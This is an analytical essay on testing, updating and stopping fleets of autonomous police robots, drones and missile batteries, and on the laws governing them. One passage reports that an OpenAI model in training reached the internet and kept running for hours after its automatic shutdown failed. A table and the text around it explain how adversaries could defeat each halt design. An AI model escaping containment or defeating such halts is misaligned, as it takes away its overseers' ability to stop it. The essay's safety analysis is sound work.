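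In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) regards any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. He sets out 16 conditions for such experiments, adapted from codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. Several describe a good staged rollout, in which experimenters should scale up deliberately, monitor the risks, and be able and willing to stop.

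Other conditions concern the people exposed, whom engineers' guides to canary releases barely mention. Those people should know about the experiment, have some say in how it runs and when it stops, and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should be exempt, get extra protection, or stand to benefit particularly. The risks and benefits should be shared fairly, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should be compensated.

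Van de Poel asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body rather than consent from each person, because individual consent would give everyone a veto and nobody can list in advance everyone a new technology might affect. The conditions on withdrawal, vulnerability and fairness are partly meant to stop a majority from exploiting a minority. Without them, a city council elected mostly by quiet districts could lawfully vote to test the robots in a troubled one.

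Policing cannot fully meet the condition that people be able to withdraw, because if anyone could opt out of being stopped, people carrying guns could too. A city could come closer by letting anyone stopped by a canary robot ask for a human officer, who would then decide what happens. Providing those officers would be too expensive for a fleet of 10,000 robots, but probably not for the first 100.

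Choosing the first district is hard because the heavily policed neighbourhood may also have the most shootings. Its residents might gain most from a better gun detector and want it first, so keeping it from them could also be unfair. The council could ask them and, if they refuse, choose the first district for each update by lottery. A lottery would spread the risk over time and give a more representative sample, but it would mean a longer wait.

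Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, examines what researchers owe the public when they test autonomous vehicles or predictive crime analytics in real conditions. Research-ethics rules often do not bind such tests, so a police trial on thousands of residents could face less ethical review than a drug trial on a dozen volunteers.

Drug trials also offer a practical idea that ordinary canaries lack, which is to limit the dose as well as the number of people. When researchers first give a new drug to people, they usually start with a few volunteers and a dose well below the one they expect to need, and they often watch the first person before treating the next. A canary exposes fewer people, but each robot in it grips as hard as it would in a full rollout.

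A police force could also limit what a new version is allowed to do at first. The machine might only speak to people in the first stage and block their way in the second, and it would gain the power to grip them only after a clean record in both. Early mistakes about umbrellas would then lead to needless orders to stand still, which are unpleasant but mostly reversible.

### Updating weapons during a war

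The assumption that an update can wait is hardest to defend in wartime. Drone makers on both sides of the war in Ukraine revise their software in weeks and sometimes days, because the enemy keeps changing its jamming. If a new version will be useful for a month, a 15-day canary takes up half that time, and soldiers may die during those 15 days whom the better drones could have protected.

A canary lasting a day or two can still catch common failures, such as drones that lose their way, but will rarely catch a wrongful killing. Much of the evidence about such killings is also lost, because an attack drone usually destroys itself. If jamming has cut the drone's link to its pilot, Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. An operator who compared a canary group of such drones with a control group would learn little more than how many had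 taken off.

On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer signed an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which tells the US armed services to use AI to speed up software development. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the instruction's safeguards. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. The services must check an AI capability's performance before deploying it and monitor it continuously afterwards. They must also keep a record of the models and important datasets behind the software, which would help investigators trace a fault.

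These are sensible rules, but Harper mentions no requirement to run a change on a few machines before the rest receive it. Human approval may also weaken as the volume of code rises. If AI tools produce ten times as many changes, an armed service has to find ten times as many reviewers, let the existing reviewers look less closely, or accept a queue, which a commander under fire will not want.

An armed force could send out a fix for jamming within a day, but hold any change to what a drone treats as a target, or to when it may attack without a pilot, for a longer trial. Few changes to targeting or autonomy are likely to be urgent enough to skip the trial. The division is imperfect because navigation faults also kill people, as in the Zaporizhzhia attack.

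### Letting the new version decide without acting

In *shadow running*, the operator installs the new version alongside the old one and gives both the same inputs. The machine acts only on the old version's decisions but records the new version's as well, and reviewers later examine the cases where the two differ.

Testing in shadow removes much of the conflict between gathering evidence and exposing people to risk. All 10,000 robots in the example could run the new detector in shadow and collect 200,000 encounters a day. A version that would use force wrongly once in 10,000 encounters would make about 20 such decisions on the first day, without acting on them. If the old and new versions disagreed once in 1,000 encounters, a small team could review the resulting 200 recordings a day. An army could run a similar test overnight on video from piloted drones, which would be fast enough even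 in wartime.

The Australian analysis of 2014 was close to a shadow run, because officials compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand. The comparison exposed the fault two years before the full launch. Waymo has used a related method that it calls simulated deployment. By 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat who could take over, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

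When the old and new versions disagree, either may be right, and reviewers may be unable to tell which. If the old detector let a man pass and the new one would have had him seized, the recording may not show what was under his coat. Reviewers also have to watch a sample of cases where the versions agree, because versions trained on similar pictures may both mistake the same umbrella for a rifle.

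Shadow running reveals even less about what happens after the decision. The recording shows only what followed the old version's choice, so the man walks on, and nobody learns whether he would have obeyed the robot, panicked or fought it. Waymo can compare its simulator with a test track because cars behave predictably. A police force could hire actors, but they would know they were in a test. Shadow running also would not reveal a fault in the gripping arm or a backlog of detainees waiting for a remote officer. It would not show how criminals exploit a weakness in the software either, because they cannot start until the software controls something.

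The most important result of Robodebt's 2015 pilot, for example, was that about 60 per cent of people did not respond. A shadow run could not have shown this, because it would not have contacted anyone.

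## How fast can a running fleet be stopped, and is stopping safe?

Some bad changes reach the whole fleet despite canaries and shadow runs, and sometimes problems arise without any new change, as in San Francisco's power cut. In either case, the operator has to stop machines that are already working among people. Some rules require a way to deactivate the machines, but how much harm this prevents depends on how quickly it works and what the machines do once stopped.

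### Notice, decide, transmit, obey

An operational halt takes four steps. A person or a program notices the harm, someone decides that it justifies a stop, the order reaches every machine, and every machine stops. The detection lag covers the first step, and the halt latency covers the last two. The decision falls between them and can take longer than either if the officer on duty has to find a superior at night.

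The imaginary police force has 10,000 robots, each with 20 encounters a day. If a faulty update made the robots wrongly grip everyone they met, there would be 200,000 cases a day, or about 139 a minute. The robots would grip about 6,250 people if they kept running for 45 minutes, as Knight Capital's trading servers did in 2012, and about 81 if they stopped after 35 seconds.

The table compares this gross failure with the subtler bad update from the earlier example, which caused one wrongful use of force in 10,000 encounters.

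| | Every encounter goes wrong | One encounter in 10,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first case | Less than half a second | 72 minutes |
| Cases during a 45-minute stop | 6,250 | 0.6 |
| Cases during a 35-second stop | 81 | Less than 0.01 |

With the subtle fault, nearly all the harm happens during the three days investigators need to confirm the first case, so the faster stop spares less than one person. A force worried about subtle faults should spend its money on detection, because a fast stop helps mainly with obvious ones.

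How sure the operator should be before stopping the fleet also depends on the kind of fault. Suppose that properly working robots prevent ten injuries a day by disarming people, and that a wrongful seizure is as bad as an injury. A needless one-day stop allows ten injuries. If an alarm suggests a gross failure, a one-day stop could avoid 200,000 wrongful seizures, so stopping is worthwhile even if the alarm has only a one in 20,000 chance of being right. If the alarm suggests the subtle fault, a one-day stop could avoid only 20 wrongful seizures, so the alarm needs at least a one in two chance of being right. A force could reasonably let a program stop the fleet on slight evidence of a gross failure, but investigate before stopping it for a subtle one.

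A few machines that miss the stop order can do much of the damage. Suppose the order reaches 9,900 robots within 35 seconds, but the other 100 are in basements without a radio signal. Together, those 100 keep seizing about 83 people an hour, so within an hour they do about as much harm as the whole fleet did in those 35 seconds.

### Four designs for a halt

The simplest design is a *stop order*. The control centre sends every robot a message with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each robot checks the signature, stops and sends back a confirmation. A robot that doesn't receive the message keeps running, so the centre needs the confirmations to know which robots are still running.

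Under a *lease*, the centre gives each robot permission to use force for, say, ten minutes, and renews it every minute. To stop the fleet, the centre stops renewing the leases. In a gross failure, a fleet that relied on this alone could seize almost 1,400 people before the last lease ran out, so it would make sense to send a stop order too, with the lease as a backup for robots that miss it. The hundred robots in basements would then seize about 14 people before their leases ran out. A one-minute lease would reduce that to one or two, but a robot would then also stop whenever it lost its signal for a minute, such as in an underpass.

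Before the machine sets off, an operator can also limit how long it may work, where, and how many times it may use force. These *preset limits* need no radio link, so they suit weapons that fly out of contact. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut had a set area and no link, so any control over them had to be preset.

Limits on each machine's use of force do little to restrain a large fleet. A patrol robot meets someone every 72 minutes on average, so in the first 45 minutes of a gross failure only about one robot in eight would meet more than one person. A limit of three uses of force per shift would prevent almost nothing in that time, and it would still allow 30,000 per shift across the fleet. Such limits protect people from a single machine that harms repeatedly. In a correlated failure, each machine may do harm only once, but many machines do so.

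The fourth design, an *automatic trip*, stops the machines when a program detects abnormal behaviour. Suppose robots that are working properly grip someone, with good reason, in one encounter in 1,000. The fleet would then make 200 grips a day, or one or two every ten minutes. If the force set the trip to stop the fleet after 20 grips within ten minutes, chance alone would almost never set it off. In a gross failure it would act after about nine seconds, before a human operator had finished reading the first report. But it would miss the subtle fault, which adds only 20 grips a day to the usual 200.

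The trip is this fast only if it counts grips across the whole fleet. A robot that counted only its own grips, and stopped after three people in a row, would take more than three and a half hours to stop, on average.

An adversary could turn each design to his own use:

| Design | An enemy jams the radio | An enemy forges or provokes a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order | The machines carry on | A stolen key can stop the whole fleet |
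| Lease | The machines stop when their leases run out | Jamming does the job, without any forgery |
| Preset limits | The limits still work | Decoys use up the permitted attacks, and false navigation signals mislead a machine about where it is |
| Automatic trip | A trip inside each machine still works, but one that watches the fleet loses its data | Staged emergencies can set it off |

The last of these needs no technical skill. Twenty people in different streets could shut down every robot in the city by pointing umbrellas like rifles at the same moment, leaving accomplices free to rob a bank. A police force could require a person to confirm the stop within a few minutes, or have the stop disable only the robots' ability to grip, so that they keep patrolling and filming.

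Jamming can keep a machine running by blocking a stop order, or halt it by blocking the renewal of its lease. Combining the two mechanisms doesn't remove the problem, because the operator still has to choose whether a machine that receives no signal should carry on. None of the four designs works if the software doesn't carry out the halt, so a dependable halt also needs a circuit, independent of the software, that can cut power to the gripper or the weapon.

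### Halts that took seconds

Financial markets have for years used automatic trips that pause trading. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. A fund manager's program was selling E-Mini contracts, whose price follows an index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while other long-term investors were also selling more than they bought. At 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m., the exchange's trip paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised, then began to rise.

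The trip is meant to break a chain reaction. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so each fall can trigger sales that cause the next one. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let buyers return and so led to the recovery. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. The recovery was fragile at first. FIA, a futures trade body, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of standing orders near the market price stayed much lower than before.

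The fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51, while the market was rising. The exchange could still halt trading for five seconds without changing the program, because every trade had to pass through the exchange. A patrol robot gripping someone's arm acts on the person directly, with no intermediary that could block it.

The pause also covered only one part of a connected system. It did not apply to individual shares, where a second shortage of buyers began at about 2.45. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that regulators approved a rule in June to stop trading in a share on all American stock markets for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes. A city would leave a similar gap if it stopped its ground robots while its drones went on using the same faulty list of suspects.

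OpenAI has built a faster version of the stop order for its own research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every job in which the company's research models produce output, including training and testing jobs. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Engineers designed it to keep working when other systems fail and, like a lease, to stop the models if it goes down itself.

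The 35 seconds the company reported in November 2026 cover only sending the stop command and carrying it out. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes a slower stop two months earlier, when a model in training reached the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. An operator who had tested only the alarm would have expected a stop within minutes.

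OpenAI also has easier conditions than a police force or an army would. Its machines are in data centres, on networks it controls, and stopping a model mid-sentence does not cause a machine to fall on someone or leave a town undefended. A fleet on city streets would probably take longer to stop, and each robot would have to stop without endangering the people around it.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

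The clearest military evidence that a halt can go wrong comes from Patriot, the US Army's main missile defence system. Patriot uses radar and computers to classify objects in the sky, and fires interceptor missiles at threats. It needs an operator to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step, so the batteries ran largely in automatic mode during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

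The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, destroyed at least eight, and prevented any damage or deaths among coalition forces. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Their computers had misclassified the first, a British Tornado, as a radar-homing missile and the second, a US Navy F-18, as a ballistic missile. US batteries fired on 11 targets in all, so nearly one in five of their engagements hit a friendly aircraft.

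About 60 Patriot batteries were operating while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so their radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Few of these observations led to an error, but the board points out that at such numbers even a very unlikely failure can kill someone. It also criticises the use of an operating method suited to heavy missile attacks, when in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

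After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried a partial halt. Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby but left their computers in automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. The system could still track threats but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to check the target again.

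Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the computers had already classified the track as a target, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F-18.

The halt had made restarting dangerous. The officer had either forgotten or never known that the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so his order to reactivate the launchers, which sounded like a precaution, was in effect an order to fire. Returning the batteries to semi-automatic mode first would have kept the decision to reactivate separate from the decision to fire. A police force that stopped its robots would also need to separate switching them back on from letting them act. If the robots stopped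 with a list of suspects still in memory, restarting them could make them seize everyone on it.

A crew can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not done so. Hawley considers this unfair and argues that the board judged with hindsight. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and a person with that training is unlikely to overrule it within seconds.

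After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved the specific shot. This made Patriot much less likely to kill another pilot, but it also removed most of the protection against ballistic missiles, because there was often too little time to get approval. No more missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. At the campaign's average of nine missiles in 30 days, three would have come during a ten-day stop.

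This halt protected people in the air but put people on the ground at risk. A commander who counted only friendly-fire deaths would miss that risk and consider the halt a complete success.

### When every machine asks for help at once

During San Francisco's blackout of 20 December 2025, the city's robotaxis stopped without anyone ordering them to, as requests for remote help piled up. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that cars stalled in junctions and on main roads, and that at least one city official said they had impeded emergency vehicles. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) adds that the blackout knocked out mobile phone networks. The blackout may therefore have made it harder for the cars to reach anyone when it had left them needing human help.

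Operators usually base the number of supervisors they hire on ordinary demand. If each patrol robot in a fleet of 10,000 asks a remote officer for help once a day, at a random time, and each request takes three minutes, the fleet keeps an average of 21 officers busy. With 30 on duty, the margin looks comfortable because only about one request in 25 has to wait.

If a power cut makes a third of the robots send requests at the same moment, the 30 officers would need about five and a half hours to answer them all, even if no other robot sends one. Answering them all at once would take 3,333 officers.

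A canary of a hundred robots would give little warning of this. It needs two officers, or one for every 50 robots, to provide about the same ordinary service as the full fleet. The full fleet needs only one for every 333, because random peaks in demand grow more slowly than the fleet. An operator can therefore use fewer officers per robot as the fleet expands and see no change on a normal day. If a third of the hundred robots needed help at once, two officers would clear the queue in 50 minutes. The full fleet would handle a shared emergency much worse because it has fewer officers per robot.

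Requiring human approval for every use of force would not solve this. In the gross failure, 30 officers would receive 139 requests a minute, so each officer would have 13 seconds per request. They could let a queue build up while the robots held people, or approve requests without properly reviewing them.

Long quiet periods also weaken supervision. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that people are bad at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening correctly at short notice, and that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice automatic. Hiring more supervisors would shorten the queue but give each one even less to do on an ordinary day.

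Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stall was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo paused service later, while city officials were urging people to stay off the roads. An earlier pause would have left some people without a ride in a dark city, but it would have reduced the requests to staff while they could still answer them.

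Koopman also argues, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Part of that proof could be a drill in which the operator makes a third of the fleet request help at once and measures how long the last car waits. A simulation could do this without blocking a street.

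The machines also need a rule for what to do if nobody answers. After two minutes without a reply, a patrol robot could release the person it is holding and move away. Some dangerous people would escape during a blackout, but the robots would not hold hundreds of harmless people for hours.

### Safe ways to stop

When Waymo finally withdrew its cars, it had them pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the jams. This took longer than switching them off would have, and it depended on the cars still being able to drive safely.

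A patrol robot presents the same problem on a smaller scale. If the operator cuts its power while it is gripping someone, the gripper may stay closed. If it stops in a doorway, it may block people escaping from a fire. An ordinary quadcopter that loses power in the air falls and may hit someone below. A safe stop might therefore mean opening the gripper, backing slowly against a wall and switching on a light, or flying to a clear area and landing.

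These manoeuvres require working software, but faulty software may be the reason for the stop. Mechanical design can replace some of them. For example, a gripper with a spring that opens it when the power fails will release people whatever the computer does. A heavy robot also needs handles or wheels so that a firefighter can push it out of a doorway. A force could try the gentle stop first, then cut power to any robot that had not confirmed it within ten seconds. In the gross failure, waiting those ten seconds would add at most 23 cases.

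Stopping an air defence battery does harm by removing protection, so no movement of the machine can make the stop safe. The operator can reduce the harm by stopping one battery at a time, or by having another system cover the area first. Neither is possible if all the batteries share a fault and nothing else can shoot down the missiles.

### The always/never dilemma

People who control nuclear weapons have faced this conflict for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his book on civilian control of US nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give a valid order, and never to go off by accident or without such an order. Measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. If a bomb stays locked until headquarters sends a code, a rogue officer cannot use it, but an enemy who destroys headquarters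 first may leave it useless. Giving officers in the field the code in advance keeps the bomb usable after such an attack, but also lets a rogue officer use it.

Under a lease, a machine that loses contact can no longer use force, like the locked bomb. If the fleet relies only on a stop order, that machine can go on fighting, which is closer to the bomb whose code is already in the field. An army at war has to choose between these rules, because the enemy will try to jam the link under either one.

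The halt must always work when a legitimate authority orders it, and never work for anyone else or by mistake. Making the automatic trip more sensitive helps with the first demand but causes more false stops. If the police force lowered the threshold from 20 grips in ten minutes to five, the trip would spare about 15 people in a gross failure. But it would also stop the whole fleet needlessly five or six times a day, when five rightful grips happened to fall within ten minutes. Officers would soon learn to override the trip, just as engineers at Meta learned to ignore checks that raised too many false alarms.

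How a machine should respond to losing contact depends on what happens while it is off. A city can manage without patrol robots for an hour by sending human officers, so its robots should lose the power to use force when they lose contact. A missile defence battery might have only minutes to save a town, and an enemy would try to jam it if jamming switched it off.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-complete automation was reasonable for Safeguard, because in a nuclear war a mistaken shot mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot used the same approach in a different setting, at lower altitudes and among many friendly aircraft.

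An army could try to keep its missile defense and spare friendly aircraft by letting a battery that loses contact fire only at ballistic missiles, which fly very differently from aircraft. That rule would probably have saved the Tornado, which the computers classified as a different kind of missile, but not the F-18, because the battery believed it was firing at a ballistic missile.

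## What do existing rules require?

Governments agreed more than a century ago that a drifting naval mine must become harmless once nobody controls it. That rule addresses lost contact for a weapon much simpler than a Patriot battery. The rules for autonomous weapons are newer, mostly weaker, and in some cases still drafts.

### Mines that disarm themselves

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid naval mines, some of which broke loose and kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats. Hague Convention VIII, which governments agreed in 1907, requires an unanchored contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it, to become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

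The one-hour rule is in effect a lease that nobody can renew. It works without a radio link or a decision, but it doesn't prevent harm within the hour, when the mine can sink a ferry as easily as a warship. The convention also had a large loophole, because countries without compliant mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible".

Amended Protocol II (1996) sets more precise limits. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, its technical annex sets two figures:

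- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days but only ten after 120. The backup therefore has to disable 99 per cent of the mines that failed to destroy themselves. A manufacturer that tests the two mechanisms separately and multiplies their failure rates assumes that the mechanisms fail independently, but a damp batch of electronics could ruin both. Showing directly that no more than one mine in 1,000 stays live would take about 3,000 mines without a failure, by the rule of three.

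The protocol is looser about scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and it let countries delay compliance for older stocks by up to nine years. But Russia and the United States are both parties, so they have accepted a numerical limit on how many weapons of one type may fail to stop.

The same figures can be applied to the imaginary police force's 10,000 robots during the gross failure, in which every encounter goes wrong. If a stop failed on 10 per cent of them, the 1,000 still running would wrongly grip about 830 people an hour. If it failed on one in 1,000, the ten still running would wrongly grip about eight people an hour.

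### The UN draft on autonomous weapons

Since 2024, a group of government experts working under the CCW has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. Four of its provisions concern halts or changes:

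- States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- They should limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapons can undertake autonomously.
- They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during use.
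- They should review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects, to check that it still complies with the laws of war.

The word "should" makes all four weaker than the draft's outright prohibitions, such as the one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The "and/or" in the deactivation clause also means that a weapon without a radio link can comply if it shuts itself down. Amended Protocol II counts a battery running down as self-deactivation. If states read the new draft the same way, almost any battery-powered drone would comply, including the ten quadcopters sent out near Bakhmut.

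The limit on engagements may be more useful. Limits on each machine do little to restrain a large fleet, but the draft refers to the scale of the operation, so a government could reasonably apply the limit to all the weapons together.

The December wording was provisional. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July and another of 3 September, the day before the experts' last session ended. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. That draft kept detailed measures for human control and added an explicit requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC proposed two additions but did not ask for a deactivation clause, which suggests that the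 July draft still had one.

The July draft dropped December's restriction to military objects. The Red Cross wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Under that rule, a drone could not lawfully have attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because propane tanks are at most military by use, not by nature.

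*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the group's final report in September as "heavily watered-down". Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but he gives a detailed account of what happened next. At the CCW's review conference in November, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. On the last night, the majority gave up one term after another to try to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but both phrases were gone by half past three.

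On 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It left open what the instrument would contain and whether it would be binding, and it gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty. For now, the UN text on deactivation is a draft that no state has to follow.

### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build these weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

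This rule stops a weapon that strays outside its limits, but not one that makes a mistake within them. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was defending the right area at the right time, but it had misidentified the aircraft.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. One of the exemptions covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment rather than people. A Patriot-like battery firing at missiles would probably qualify. It could then skip the senior review, but not the testing, even though this kind of system has the best-documented fatal errors.

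The directive covers changes more thoroughly than the UN draft does. After the first operational tests, the armed services must test any further change to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. If a change introduces a new operating state, that state may need its own tests. A new version needs fresh senior approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

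Before fielding a weapon, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast correction reduces the time a bad version stays in use, but the same channel can deliver a bad change just as quickly, as Cloudflare found. The directive does not limit how many weapons may receive a change at first.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly wait for an operator to approve each attack. The Pentagon would class a drone used that way as semi-autonomous. A new setting or order, which may not look like a change to the weapon, could quickly make an entire fleet autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to do this without approval, so the safeguard depends on commanders recognising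 that the setting matters and obeying the directive.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving the reasons and the expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon need not tell the committees if it later extends the waiver. The committees would receive the notice after the Pentagon had made its decision, and perhaps after the weapon was in use.

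### The revision due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No replacement appears to be public, and the Pentagon's directives website still carries the January 2023 version. Congress may learn of a new version before the public does, because a 2023 law requires a briefing within 30 days of any change.

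The memorandum already affects who could stop a military fleet. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

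Such a rule makes sense because a supplier with a remote off switch could disarm soldiers in battle, as could anyone who stole the key. The ban on unapproved modifications would also make it harder for a supplier to send a faulty file to every machine at once, as CrowdStrike did. But a supplier may be the first to discover a fault, because it knows the software best and may see the same problem in other customers' systems. Under the memorandum it can warn the government but can't stop the machines.

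### The Senate bill

Congress could write much of the directive into law, which would make it harder for a defence secretary to drop. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would repeat the directive's rule about breaking off an engagement or consulting an operator, and its requirement to test later changes. It would also require operators to keep a means of deactivating systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior".

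A weapon's verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". Three years seems long for software that its makers may revise every few weeks. The separate duty to test changes would partly address this, but only if the testers can keep up. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

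The bill also has an exemption for weapons that no human operator continuously monitors. It would free them from the bill's main requirements, including the one that operators must be able to deactivate a weapon. To use the exemption, the defence secretary would have to find the weapon safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days. Any one of those committees could block the exemption by objecting.

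The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of this text, and parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, into its draft of the annual defence act. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require mechanisms to intervene in or end a weapon's use of force, but only "when appropriate given system design". The bill is stricter about changes, because the Pentagon's test director would have to certify a weapon that works without supervision before it is fielded, which includes retesting it after any significant software update.

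The committee also adopted Kelly's idea of a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An operator could use such a record to detect a bad software change before it killed anyone, if the entries showed which version each weapon was running. The record would stay inside the Pentagon, which under Kelly's bill would brief Congress on it in secret twice a year.

None of this was law by late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the defence act. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its version, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes. The shorter House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures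 for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

### Rules for police robots

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest stop requirement of any of these laws. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a patrol robot, that would presumably mean opening the gripper before cutting the power.

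The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes parts of policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products. The list covers systems that profile suspects, assess how likely someone is to offend or identify people by their faces at a distance. A detector that only estimates whether a passer-by is holding a gun might not be on the list. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

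Independent regulators enforce the Act, usually data protection authorities in the case of police systems. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, the regulator can order the supplier or the police to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. No military text gives an outside authority the power to halt a system. But lawmakers designed the procedure for defective products, not emergencies. The subtler fault in the earlier example causes 20 wrongful uses of force a day, so it would harm about 420 people if the police took the full three weeks to act.

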